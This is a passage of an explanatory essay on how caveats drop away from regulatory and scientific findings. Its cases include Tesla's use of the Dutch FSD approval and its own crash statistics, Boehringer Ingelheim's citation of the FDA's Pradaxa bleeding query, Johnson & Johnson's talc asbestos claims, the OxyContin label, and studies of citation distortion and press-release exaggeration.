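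The quality of the Dutch review therefore matters more than it would if the decision applied only in the Netherlands. Reuters obtained hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and several regulators. They show that Tesla repeatedly tried to make RDW's examination less intensive and pushed, with some success, to set the terms and methods of the tests. Dutch staff often replied by stressing "shared" or "mutual" objectives. Five experts on autonomous vehicle regulation who read the emails for Reuters raised concerns about RDW's impartiality.

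RDW did not comment on the emails, but told Reuters that it assesses all manufacturers' systems objectively and independently, and that contact with a manufacturer is a routine part of the process. The point about contact is fair, since an authority can't test a complex system for 18 months without talking to the company that built it. Friendly emails also don't show that RDW ignored a bad result. Tesla's influence over the test methods is a more serious concern, but outsiders can't judge it without seeing the methods.

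### Tesla's own statistics

Tesla also sent regulators its own safety figures, both while RDW was reviewing FSD and after RDW approved it. These figures are separate from the Dutch finding, but people who cite "the data" on FSD may mean either.

Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* reports that, soon after the Dutch approval, a Tesla policy manager asked Swedish regulators for a similar one and attached slides with American safety figures. In the slides, Tesla claimed that its cars using FSD travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average US driver, and that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives. The second figure assumed that FSD-equipped Teslas would replace every vehicle in the United States, including freight trucks and motorcycles.

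The first figure compared Tesla crashes in which airbags deployed with a US rate that included much less severe crashes. Airbags deploy in only about 18 percent of the crashes reported to US police. If an analyst counted only crashes with airbag deployment for one group of cars and all reported crashes for an identical group, the first group would seem to travel more than five times as far between crashes. Reuters did not say which crashes the US rate included, so the real distortion may be smaller. Tesla also compared its cars with the average US vehicle, which is much older and has fewer safety features.

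Tesla's European study compared cars driven by Tesla's professional drivers using FSD with cars driven by ordinary owners. The FSD cars had covered too few miles to compare crash rates, so Tesla instead counted driving behaviours such as hard braking, sharp cornering, honking and indicator use. Seven traffic-safety researchers reviewed the work for Reuters. They thought hard braking could be a reasonable proxy for danger, though its relation to crash rates is not well established. They considered honking and indicator use poor proxies. All seven said the study provided no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

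| Evidence | Who produced it | What it compares | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Dutch approval | RDW, partly from Tesla's data | The European version of FSD with the current legal requirements | RDW has published no crash rates |
| Tesla's European study | Tesla | FSD with professional drivers, and Teslas driven by their owners | It counts driving behaviours, not crashes |
| Tesla's US statistics | Tesla | American Teslas using FSD with the average US vehicle | The crashes, the vehicles' ages and the software all differ |

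Tesla had also sent RDW a link to its US safety report in November 2024. RDW told Reuters that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics", but did not say whether it had assessed Tesla's. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, said that people could doubt Tesla's safety claim but that the claim had played no part in RDW's assessment, according to ANP's *Karremans zet vraagtekens bij claim Tesla, maar zonder gevolgen* (2026). If so, the flaws in Tesla's statistics do not undermine the approval, and the approval is not evidence for the statistics.

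In May, a Greek regulator explained the country's plan to approve FSD by citing data "from the other side of the Atlantic" that the regulator said showed a very significant drop in accidents. The Greek transport ministry would not tell Reuters whether the data were Tesla's. Whatever their source, they concerned a version of FSD that RDW had said was not comparable to the European one. A Norwegian official was more careful, telling Tesla drivers who wrote in citing the company's safety report that its figures were "self-produced" and hard to relate to official accident statistics.

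### Questions RDW has not fully answered

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, wrote to RDW six days after the approval. In the first of nine questions in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC asked for the evidence that FSD improves road safety beyond what automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping, which are already mandatory in the EU, would achieve. A car with those features is a better comparison for judging FSD's benefits than a car with no safety features. ETSC argued that existing research had found no convincing benefit from assisted driving beyond what those features provide.

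ETSC also asked whether RDW had tested FSD in other member states and at night, whether the system could detect when a driver was holding a phone, and how RDW had assessed the risk that drivers would come to rely on it too much over weeks or months. Later that month, ETSC objected that a committee meeting in private might allow hands-off driving across Europe based on a single national approval.

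After the parliamentary debate, RDW gave the amount of testing and the comparison group, and said that Tesla must now report on FSD's performance monthly instead of yearly. It added that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents". But it did not publish evidence of a benefit beyond the mandatory systems, or say whether it had tested at night. It said it cannot always give details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type approval.

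Tesla has a legitimate interest in keeping its software designs from competitors, but it is harder to see why the number of crashes or hard-braking events in each group would need the same protection. While these counts are secret, a foreign authority may be able to check RDW's reasoning, as Traficom tried to do, but the public can see only RDW's conclusion.

### Changes to the system and the EU vote

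The system now on offer differs from the one RDW approved in April. On 3 November, RDW accepted changes that Tesla had requested. *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists them. Drivers can now let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 10 percent, and this setting returns to zero each time the car starts. The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. RDW concluded that the changes would not make the car drive worse or have unexpected effects, so it left the approval document unchanged and notified the nine other countries that had recognised it.

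RDW's reason for applying its earlier finding to the new software is fairly convincing, because a lower speed limit is unlikely to make the earlier tests less reassuring. The changes also show that the other countries did not simply accept the Dutch finding. RDW had approved the 50 percent setting in April, but Germany made its support conditional on the new name and the 10 percent limit, and France objected to the speed setting and to the driver monitoring, which Tesla has since tightened.

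Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reported on 2 December that the European Commission had confirmed that Tesla must make further safety-related adjustments before receiving EU-wide approval.

The EU committee had not voted on FSD as of 5 December 2026. It had discussed the system at two earlier meetings, and the Commission has moved the next one from 1 to 15 December, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Approval needs the support of at least 15 countries with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. France announced on 4 December that it would vote yes, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). If Germany and all 12 countries that already allow the system also vote yes, Tesla will still need one more country. A rejection would invalidate the national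 approvals, including the Dutch one.

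## What happened when drug and cosmetic makers cited the FDA's limited checks?

NHTSA took almost 16 months to explain how little work it had done to produce its 40 percent figure. The FDA was more open in November 2012, when it published a quick comparison of two blood thinners and described the comparison's main weaknesses the same day. The maker of one of the drugs still cited the result in support of the drug's safety without mentioning those weaknesses.

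### The bleeding reports

Boehringer Ingelheim's Pradaxa (dabigatran) reduces the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. The FDA approved it in October 2010 as an alternative to warfarin, a much older drug. Both drugs prevent clots, so both can cause dangerous bleeding.

In the months after approval, the FDA received many reports of serious and fatal bleeding in Pradaxa users. The reporting rate was unusually high, and higher than for warfarin at the time, according to Ross Southworth, Reichman and Unger (2013), in *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding*. But doctors may be more likely to report bleeding on a new drug than on warfarin, where it is a known risk. The three FDA officials thought this "stimulated reporting" had distorted the comparison, according to Journal Watch (2013).

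FDA therefore could not interpret the safety signal from the reports alone. It needed to know how many patients were taking each drug and how many of them bled. In December 2011 it announced that it was using Mini-Sentinel, the pilot version of a system for monitoring drugs through insurance records, to compare new users of the two drugs and find out whether patients on Pradaxa were really bleeding more often than patients on warfarin.

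### What the query counted

FDA sent the query to the organisations that held the records in August 2012. It covered the period from 19 October 2010, the day of Pradaxa's approval, to 31 December 2011. The main version included only patients diagnosed with atrial fibrillation in the 183 days before they started the drug. The query excluded patients who had taken either drug in those 183 days or had already had the kind of bleed in question. The outcomes were bleeding in the stomach or intestines (gastrointestinal bleeding) and bleeding in the brain, if the patient went to hospital or an emergency department.

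Mini-Sentinel's *Modular Program Report* gives these results for gastrointestinal bleeding:

- Pradaxa: 16 bleeds among 10,599 patients ÷ 1.03 million days at risk = 1.6 per 100,000 days
- Warfarin: 160 bleeds among 43,541 patients ÷ 4.57 million days at risk = 3.5 per 100,000 days

There were 8 cases of brain bleeding on Pradaxa and 109 on warfarin, or 0.8 and 2.4 per 100,000 days. Warfarin users had about twice the rate of gastrointestinal bleeding and three times the rate of brain bleeding of Pradaxa users. The average Pradaxa patient contributed only 97 days, so the query measured bleeding in roughly the first three months of treatment.

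The analysts also ran versions with different entry rules. When they dropped the requirement for atrial fibrillation, they still found gastrointestinal rates of 1.6 and 3.1 in the Mini-Sentinel data. No version adjusted for differences between the patients on the two drugs, so if doctors gave Pradaxa to healthier people, every version would make it look safer than it was.

The groups differed at least in age. About 64 percent of the Pradaxa patients were 65 or older, compared with 75 percent of the warfarin patients, and older people bleed more.

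### The caveats

FDA's *Update on the risk for serious bleeding events with the anticoagulant Pradaxa* (2012) acknowledged that the estimates did not account for age, other illnesses or other differences that might affect bleeding. Nobody had checked the diagnosis codes against medical records, and the insured patients did not necessarily represent the US population. FDA was still reviewing the issue and had planned a pair of more careful studies.

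FDA put these limits near the end of the announcement, in a data summary. The main message, near the top, was that bleeding rates with new use of Pradaxa "do not appear to be higher" than with warfarin. The raw numbers seemed to show that Pradaxa patients bled much less, so FDA's weaker wording already allowed for some of the uncertainty.

The query report opens with the caveat that Mini-Sentinel data are meant to complement trials and other evidence, and that FDA's decision to run a query does not mean doctors should change what they prescribe or patients should stop taking the drug. This guards against unnecessary alarm, but there is no similar warning against taking a favourable result as proof of safety.

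FDA also made one claim broader than its evidence when it called the result consistent with RE-LY, the trial of 18,000 patients that had supported Pradaxa's approval. The claim was true of serious bleeding as a whole, which was about equally common on the two drugs in the trial, but not of gastrointestinal bleeding. *A new era of stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation*, a review of the trials, notes that gastrointestinal bleeding was significantly more frequent with the 150 mg dose of Pradaxa than with warfarin. On one of its two outcomes, the query's result was the opposite of the randomised trial's, which should have been a reason to suspect the query.

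### "Reinforces safety data"

Boehringer Ingelheim responded the same day with a press release, *FDA Mini-Sentinel Assessment Reinforces Safety Data of Pradaxa® (dabigatran etexilate mesylate)* (2012). It reproduced FDA's main finding accurately and linked to the full announcement, but did not mention that the comparison was unadjusted or that nobody had checked the diagnoses. A company executive, Sabine Luik, said that the findings "support the safety of PRADAXA when used as directed".

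According to the required safety information further down, the 150 mg dose had caused more gastrointestinal bleeding than warfarin in the trial, and patients aged 75 and over might have a greater risk of major bleeding on Pradaxa. The evidence against the headline was therefore in the same document, but in a part that most people skip.

Others left the comparison with warfarin out of their headline or opening. The National Blood Clot Alliance's *FDA Assessment Reinforces Safety Data of Pradaxa* (2012), which borrowed most of the company's title, began by saying that the assessment showed "no increased bleeding risk" in Pradaxa patients. Taken literally, this is false, because any drug that prevents clots makes bleeding more likely. The group later quoted a doctor who gave the comparison with warfarin. The medical news site Healio (2012) used the headline "Pradaxa not linked to excess bleeding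 risk" and named warfarin in the text.

In March 2013, the three FDA officials described the query in the New England Journal of Medicine. According to the trade magazine MM+M (2013), they listed its limitations, including the lack of adjustment and of a detailed review of medical records. Five days after the article appeared, Boehringer Ingelheim issued *FDA Perspective Published in The New England Journal of Medicine Reinforces Safety* (2013), which again omitted those limitations. The article mostly explained a four-month-old finding, but the company could now cite a leading journal for it.

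The second release also included a new warning that patients with mechanical heart valves must not take Pradaxa. A trial in these patients had stopped early because those on Pradaxa had more clots and more bleeding than those on warfarin. The claim that a drug is "safe when used as directed" can remain true after a discovery like this because the directions are changed to take account of it.

### The Medicare study

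In May 2014, the FDA announced the results of a much larger study, which used records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people (FDA, 2014). The study included more than 134,000 patients aged 65 or over who started one of the drugs between October 2010 and December 2012.

This time the analysts tried to compare similar patients. They estimated how likely each patient was to receive Pradaxa, based on age, illnesses, other medicines and other characteristics. They then paired each Pradaxa user with a warfarin user who had a similar estimate, a method called propensity score matching. The matching balances only what the records contain, so unrecorded differences, such as over-the-counter aspirin use, could still affect the result.

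The study reports hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events occur in two groups. A ratio of 1.28 means that, at any given time, the event rate was 28 percent higher for patients on Pradaxa than for those on warfarin.

| Outcome in the Medicare study | Pradaxa, per 1,000 patient-years | Warfarin, per 1,000 patient-years | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major gastrointestinal bleeding | 34.2 | 26.5 | 1.28 (1.14–1.44) |
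| Bleeding in the brain | 3.3 | 9.6 | 0.34 (0.26–0.46) |
| Stroke caused by a clot | 11.3 | 13.9 | 0.80 (0.67–0.96) |
| Heart attack | 15.7 | 16.9 | 0.92 (0.78–1.08) |
| Death | 32.6 | 37.8 | 0.86 (0.77–0.96) |

The company's broad claim held up fairly well. Brain bleeding is often the most feared complication of these drugs, and its rate with Pradaxa was newly estimated at about a third of the rate with warfarin, almost the same as in the crude query. Rates of major bleeding of all kinds were about equal, at 42.7 and 43.9 per 1,000 patient-years. Patients on Pradaxa also had fewer strokes and deaths, and the FDA still considered the drug's benefits greater than its risks.

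The reassurance about gastrointestinal bleeding did not hold for these patients. Based on the Medicare rates, every 1,000 patients treated with Pradaxa for a year would have about eight more major gastrointestinal bleeds, six fewer brain bleeds and five fewer deaths. Many patients would accept that trade-off, but a patient with a history of stomach ulcers might not, and would need to know about it to choose.

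I.M. Matters' *Greater bleeding risk with dabigatran than warfarin in Medicare patients* (2014) reports that the increase occurred in women aged 75 or over and men aged 85 or over, while younger patients had about the same risk on either drug. The FDA study also found no reduction in deaths among women over 85. The article's headline, which also covers a second Medicare study, is too broad for FDA's results, since the risk of brain bleeding was much lower on dabigatran.

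The gastrointestinal risk also varied with dose. About one in six Pradaxa patients took 75 mg twice a day, and their risk was close to that on warfarin. The hazard ratio for the usual dose of 150 mg twice a day was 1.51, so the overall figure of 1.28 understates the increase for most users.

### Did age explain the difference?

FDA suggested that the two analyses might differ on gastrointestinal bleeding because the Medicare patients were older. It also noted that the query could not adjust rigorously for other differences. Age is a plausible explanation because the extra bleeding in the Medicare study occurred in the oldest patients, and in RE-LY the risk of gastrointestinal bleeding with Pradaxa relative to warfarin rose with age.

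But the query's tables show that older patients bled less on Pradaxa. If age were the main reason, they should have bled more on it as well.

| Age | Gastrointestinal bleeds per 100,000 days on Pradaxa | Gastrointestinal bleeds per 100,000 days on warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| 65–74 | 1.6 (5 bleeds) | 2.5 (34 bleeds) |
| 75–84 | 2.9 (8 bleeds) | 4.8 (76 bleeds) |
| 85 and over | 1.1 (1 bleed) | 4.3 (25 bleeds) |

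The Pradaxa numbers are small, but they can be combined. If Pradaxa patients in these three age groups had bled at the warfarin rate for their age, there would have been about 25 bleeds instead of 14. The age difference between the two drug groups within the query explains little of this gap. Across all ages, Pradaxa patients had 16 bleeds, compared with 36 predicted from the overall warfarin rate and 33 predicted from the warfarin rate for each age group.

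Something other than age must therefore explain most of the gap. Before matching, Pradaxa users in the Medicare data were less likely than warfarin users to have chronic kidney disease, which raises the risk of bleeding, and the same was probably true of the patients in the query. The query may also have missed bleeds. Among patients aged 65 and over, its figures work out to 7.6 gastrointestinal bleeds per 1,000 patient-years on Pradaxa and 14.0 on warfarin. The Medicare rates were much higher, especially for Pradaxa, even though that study counted only major bleeds.

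A later study using the same monitoring network supports the view that the patients differed in health. Alan Go of Kaiser Permanente and colleagues matched 25,289 new users of each drug and found that bleeding outside the brain was only 11 percent less frequent on Pradaxa, a difference that could be due to chance. The study covered a broader outcome than gastrointestinal bleeding and a longer period, so it doesn't directly correct the query. Still, most of Pradaxa's apparent advantage disappeared once the analysts compared similar patients. They also found more heart attacks on Pradaxa, though the size of that effect varied with the method. Healio headlined its 2017 news report *Dabigatran safe, effective alternative to warfarin for AF*.

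Randomised trials assign drugs by chance, so healthier patients are not more likely to be given one drug than the other. Researchers who pooled trials of Pradaxa against warfarin found a risk ratio for gastrointestinal bleeding of 1.41, according to the summary in the NHS's *A Comparison of Results*. *Risk of Gastrointestinal Bleeding Among Dabigatran Users*, however, found similar risks on the two drugs in commercially insured patients. Together, the evidence suggests that Pradaxa increases gastrointestinal bleeding in older patients but has little or no such effect in younger ones. It gives little support to the query's estimate that Pradaxa halves the risk.

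FDA still had a good reason to publish the query quickly. The raw reports were already discouraging some doctors from prescribing Pradaxa, and patients who stop taking a blood thinner can have strokes. In a later study, FDA's David Graham and colleagues suggested that fear of bleeding might partly explain why US doctors had used a rival drug, rivaroxaban, two to three times as often. MDedge reported that rivaroxaban caused substantially more bleeding than Pradaxa. A doctor who treats unadjusted reports as proof of danger is mistaken, as is a company that cites an unadjusted query as proof of safety.

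### Testing talc for asbestos

The FDA's checks on cosmetics are a weaker basis for broad safety claims than its checks on drugs. Companies can sell cosmetics without FDA approval, and the agency needs sound evidence of harm before it can act against a product. Like a car, a cosmetic can stay on the market without ever passing a government safety test.

Talc, a mineral used in baby powder and make-up, can occur near asbestos in the ground, and asbestos causes cancer when inhaled. FDA's *Talc* describes a survey from 2009 and 2010 in which a contracted laboratory, AMA Analytical Services, found no asbestos in any sample. FDA had asked nine talc suppliers for samples, but only four sent any. The agency concluded that the results were informative but did not prove that most or all talc products on the US market were likely to be free of asbestos.

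The low response rate is a serious weakness. Suppliers that suspected a problem had a reason not to send samples, so the four that did may have had cleaner talc than the five that did not.

For the next survey, FDA bought the products itself and gave them to the laboratory without identifying them. In 2019 the laboratory found asbestos in 9 of 52 samples. FDA had deliberately included some products that others had reported as contaminated, and FDA (2020) warned against treating the result as the frequency of contamination on the market. The Environmental Working Group, a campaign organisation, nevertheless announced in a headline that FDA tests had found asbestos in nearly 20 percent of cosmetics products. That is roughly right for the products tested (17 percent), but a reader would easily take it as a figure for cosmetics in general.

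The laboratory then found no asbestos in any of 50 samples in 2021 (FDA, 2021), or in another 50 in each of the next two surveys (FDA, 2022; FDA, 2024). If FDA had picked 50 products at random from a market in which 5 percent were contaminated, it would still have had about a 1 in 13 chance of finding no asbestos. With 150 products, the chance would fall below 1 in 2,000. But FDA chose products for their type, price, popularity and appeal to children, so these calculations give only a rough idea of what the surveys could have missed.

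A negative test also means only that the laboratory detected no asbestos in the powder it examined. In its survey summary, FDA described the 2021 samples as negative for "detectable asbestos." The qualification matters because US agencies and the World Health Organization generally agree that there is no known safe level of asbestos exposure, according to FDA's 2020 summary.

### Johnson & Johnson and the positive bottle

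Johnson & Johnson, which made the best-known talc baby powder, treated negative tests as much stronger evidence. In a statement rejecting a Reuters investigation, the company wrote that thousands of tests by regulators and leading laboratories "prove our baby powder has never contained asbestos". It added that regulators had tested its talc and its mines and "always found our talc to be asbestos-free".

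No number of clean samples can prove that a product sold for more than a century never contained asbestos. Thousands of negative tests are good evidence that contamination was uncommon in what the laboratories tested, provided the methods were sensitive enough. They provide little information about batches that nobody sampled.

In October 2019, the FDA announced that it had found trace amounts of asbestos in a bottle of Johnson's Baby Powder bought online. Johnson & Johnson recalled the lot it came from, about 33,000 bottles. Eleven days later, the company's *15 New Tests from the Same Bottle of Johnson’s Baby Powder* (2019) reported that two outside laboratories had found no asbestos in 15 new tests of that bottle or in 48 tests of other samples from the lot.

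The company suggested that laboratory contamination might have caused the positive result, as had happened during its own retesting. One laboratory prepared five samples in a spare room, three tested positive, and the staff traced the asbestos to a portable air conditioner. The episode shows that false positives are possible, but it happened in a different laboratory from FDA's and is not evidence that FDA's sample was contaminated in the same way.

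The FDA stood by its result. Its officials told Reuters that asbestos is not evenly spread through talc and that there was no standard test for it, either of which could explain the disagreement, according to Claims Journal. Steve Musser, a senior FDA scientist, said the company would call the product free of asbestos based on its tests, "and we would say the opposite for that sample". Musser's claim covered only one sample, but the company's retests, even if all correct, could not establish that the whole product was free of asbestos.

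In the same press release, Johnson & Johnson listed "FDA's own testing as recently as last month" among the tests confirming that its powder contained no asbestos. It relied on FDA's negative results while disputing the positive one. A company may have good grounds to question a particular test, but it should then ask whether the negative results could be wrong too, for example because nobody examined the part of the powder that contained asbestos.

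The dispute has ended, but there is still no standard test. The FDA proposed mandatory testing methods in December 2024 but withdrew the proposal in November 2025, saying that it needed to consider public comments further.

### The sentence on the OxyContin label

The makers of Pradaxa and baby powder cited checks that FDA had carried out. Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, had a more useful sales tool, a favourable sentence in the label that FDA approved in 1995. The sentence said that delayed absorption, as provided by the tablets, "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug".

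The words "is believed" were accurate, because the sentence rested on an assumption about how the tablets worked, not on a study of whether people abused them less. FDA officials later told the US Government Accountability Office, for a 2003 report to Congress on OxyContin, that they had expected slow absorption to prevent an immediate high. The drug was absorbed slowly only if patients swallowed the tablets whole, and people who crushed them got the full dose at once.

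Purdue's sales staff made the claim broader and more certain. Purdue Frederick, the company that marketed OxyContin, pleaded guilty in 2007 to misbranding it with intent to defraud or mislead. In a statement of facts agreed with prosecutors, the company admitted that some employees had told doctors OxyContin was less addictive and less prone to abuse than other opioids. Sales representatives had also told some doctors that the drug was harder to extract for injection, although the company's own study had shown that an abuser could extract most of it from a tablet.

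Opioid marketers used other weak evidence, including a short 1980 letter about addiction, but doctors had more reason to trust an FDA-approved sentence on the drug's label. The FDA had that sentence removed in 2001, after the drug had been on sale for more than five years.

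## How do the limits on a finding get lost as it is repeated?

Later writers dropped the limits of the 1980 letter on addiction much as others did with the findings on Autopilot and Pradaxa, although the letter came from two university researchers rather than a regulator. Researchers have counted how often writers drop such limits in scientific papers, university press releases and news stories, but the evidence about commercial incentives and secrecy comes mostly from individual cases.

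### A letter about hospital patients

Jane Porter and Hershel Jick examined the files of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction in patients with no history of it, or about one for every 3,000 patients given a narcotic, and concluded that addiction was rare in medical patients without such a history. They did not state how long the patients took the drugs or whether anyone checked on them after they went home, so their letter was little help in judging the risk to someone who takes opioids for back pain for a year.

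The letter's title, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics", left out both the hospital setting and the patients' history, so anyone who saw only the title in a reference list would not have known about either limit.

*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) identified 608 articles that cited the letter, and two reviewers independently assessed how each one presented it. Of these, 439 (72 percent) cited it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (81 percent) did not mention that the patients were in hospital. At least 322 articles, more than half of the total, must therefore have repeated the conclusion without its most important limit.

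CBS News quoted one article that described pain patients with no history of abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction". The article kept one of the limits on Porter and Jick's finding, the patients' history, but left out that the patients were in hospital and changed "rare" to "no risk".

Eleven other letters that the same journal published around that time had a median of 11 citations. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*, citations of Porter and Jick's letter more than doubled in 1996, just after the FDA approved OxyContin. Marketing may have caused the jump, but a new opioid would also have led to more articles about opioids, and their writers needed something to cite on addiction. Leung and colleagues believe the citations contributed to the opioid crisis by easing doctors' worries. That is plausible, but they counted citations and did not study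 what doctors prescribed.

The letter is an extreme case, and people studied it because it had gone wrong. For a more typical error rate, Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 statements against their cited sources. About 17 percent of the statements were wrong, and 8 percent were seriously wrong, which usually meant that the source did not support the claim. The rate has not improved since the 1980s. It may understate how often limits are lost, because a checker could accept a statement that leaves out who the patients were.

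*The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) cites a check of 3,347 claims about earlier research in psychology journals. About 19 percent of the claims either left out crucial nuances or misrepresented the research entirely.

### How repetition adds authority

Most of these checks compare one article with one source. The neurologist Steven Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, instead mapped how a single belief spread through 242 papers and 675 citations. Many specialists thought that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscle fibres produced beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that it damaged the fibres.

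Ten of the papers reported experiments that bore directly on the belief. Four, all from the same laboratory, supported it, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to these experiments, about 50 each, compared with about two each for the other six. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them.

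Greenberg called this pattern citation bias. He used the term amplification for when writers support a claim by citing papers that contain no data on it. In this network, 95 percent of all citation chains ran through four review articles by one research group, and hundreds of supportive citations led back to very few experiments. The European approvals of Tesla's Full Self-Driving may be another example of amplification, to the extent that other countries relied on the Dutch tests.

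He grouped several other distortions under the name invention:

- **Citation diversion:** a writer cites a paper but changes its meaning. One team had found none of the protein's precursor in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this as confirmation.
- **Citation transmutation:** a hypothesis becomes a fact only because people cite it. Researchers had suggested that the amyloid deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited them for the flat statement that the deposits came first.
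- **Dead end citation:** the cited paper does not address the claim. This was true of 9 of the 37 citations given for the idea that amyloid came first.
- **Back door invention:** a writer cites a conference abstract as if it were a full, peer-reviewed paper.

Greenberg measured these patterns for one belief, which he chose himself, and did not test whether it was true. But other researchers have found similar patterns elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a "frenzy of mutual citation" among those who believe in surgically removing colorectal cancer that has spread to the lungs. A paper that questioned the operation's effectiveness received two citations in the same network. *Pseudoaddiction* (Greene and Chambers, 2015) traces the idea that patients who seem addicted to opioids may really be undertreated for pain. By 2014 the idea had appeared in 224 articles,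 none of which included a test of it.

Copying from an intermediate source can also make a citation less accurate. Chen and colleagues used software to score 13 million pairs of sentences for similarity in meaning, pairing each citing sentence with the closest matching finding in the cited paper. Citing sentences matched the original paper less closely when their writers also cited a later paper about it, and they tended to be less accurate when the later paper was less accurate. A similarity score cannot distinguish a harmless paraphrase from one that drops an important limit. Still, the result fits the history of the 40 percent figure, which became less accurate after Tesla restated it and journalists repeated Tesla's version.

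### From "is believed to" to "is"

In the 1970s, the French philosopher Bruno Latour spent nearly two years watching hormone researchers at work in a Californian laboratory. In the book that followed, Latour and Woolgar (1979), in *Laboratory Life*, sorted scientists' statements into five types, according to how much the speaker qualified them:

1. Conjectures, often at the end of a paper or in private conversation.
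2. Tentative claims that draw attention to how much evidence there is, such as "it is unlikely that".
3. Claims that come with a reference, or with a phrase such as "is generally assumed".
4. Flat statements of the kind found in textbooks.
5. Things so widely accepted that nobody bothers to mention them.

Latour and Woolgar used the term "modalities" for words that qualify a claim, as when a scientist writes that the structure of a hormone "was reported to be X" instead of "is X". They argued that scientists try to persuade colleagues to drop the modalities and borrow the statement as fact. They also examined the 53 papers that cited one article from the laboratory they studied. By their count, 31 simply borrowed its conclusion, four confirmed it with new data and one raised doubts.

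The 31 may still have been right. Kuukkanen, in *Demystification of early Latour*, explains that a "fact" in this account is a statement that people no longer qualify, and that Latour was not denying that reality exists. Qualifiers often disappear because the evidence has become overwhelming. A study showing that people abused the tablets less would have justified removing the words "is believed" from the OxyContin label, but Purdue's staff dropped them without such a study.

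Even careful reporters drop a finding's limits when they repeat it. Leung and colleagues wrote that they *believed* citations of the 1980 letter had *contributed* to the opioid crisis. WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers Regrets That It Fed The Opioid Crisis* said that, according to their article, misrepresentations of the letter "led to a dramatic increase" in prescribing. The reporter also quoted the original sentence afterward, so readers could see the difference.

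Latour and Woolgar also warned that a qualifier can strengthen a statement. A reference may remind readers that a fallible person made the claim, but it may also lend weight to a claim that would otherwise look unsupported. This matters for regulatory findings because a company may drop the caveats but keep the agency's name, as Tesla and Boehringer Ingelheim did. A regulatory finding is useful to a company mainly because of who made it, unlike a scientific claim, which may lose its author's name as it becomes common knowledge.

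The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who had studied nuclear missile guidance, proposed that doubt about a technology depends on a person's distance from it. People who produce the knowledge have some doubts because they know its weak points. People who use the knowledge and are committed to it, but did not produce it, have the fewest doubts. Doubt rises again among outsiders who distrust the institutions involved or prefer a different technology. The title of MacKenzie's chapter, *The Certainty Trough* (1998), refers to the low point that committed users occupy on a graph of uncertainty against distance.

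NHTSA called its crash comparison "cursory" in 2018, after Tesla had been citing the result with much more confidence, which fits this idea. But Tesla had also supplied the data, so it was partly a producer. RDW doesn't fit well either, because it ran the tests itself and still made a broader claim than it needed to. MacKenzie presented the curve as a schematic summary of several pieces of research, not a plot of measurements, so it is best treated as a suggestion about where to expect overconfidence.

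### Exaggeration in press releases

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined where exaggeration in science news, often blamed on journalists, began. The study compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading UK universities in 2011, with the journal articles behind them and with 668 related national news stories. It counted a press release or news story as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article.

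| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the press release did | News that exaggerated when the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice than in the article | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A stronger causal claim based on a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying results from animals or cells to people more freely | 36% | 86% | 10% |

By these percentages, roughly three quarters of the stories with exaggerated advice followed a press release that had already exaggerated it, and journalists introduced the exaggeration in the rest. Scientists shared responsibility for the press releases with press officers, since universities seldom issue one without the scientists' approval.

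The study was observational, so it shows that exaggerated press releases and exaggerated news go together, but not that one causes the other. Some research may be tempting to overstate, and a press officer and a journalist could each have overstated it independently. Sumner and colleagues acknowledged this, but pointed out that journalists take many of their quotes and study details from press releases, which makes direct copying likely. To measure the effect of a press release's wording, researchers would have to vary it at random.

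The comparison also uses the journal article as its baseline, so a press release that repeated any exaggeration already in the article would count as accurate.

A follow-up, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found exaggerated causal claims in 28 percent of the relevant press releases in 2014 and 13 percent in 2015, after the first study had received wide publicity. The researchers could not rule out other causes for this drop, and the fall in exaggerated news was not statistically significant. The link between press releases and news remained strong.

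None of these press releases came from a company defending its product, so we cannot use the university figures to estimate how often companies exaggerate. Companies have more money at stake and may face legal penalties that universities do not.

### Who gains from a broader claim?

University press offices gain little news coverage by exaggerating, though they may do it for that reason. In all three of Sumner and colleagues' comparisons, exaggerated press releases were about seven percentage points more likely to produce a news story, but each difference could have been due to chance. Press releases with caveats did not get less coverage, though few had any.

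Greenberg thought scientists had an incentive to repeat a popular belief, sound or not, because doing so helps them publish and win grants. He obtained nine successful grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health and found citation bias or invention in eight. Such distortions therefore do not prevent funding, but he would have needed to compare unsuccessful proposals to find out whether they help.

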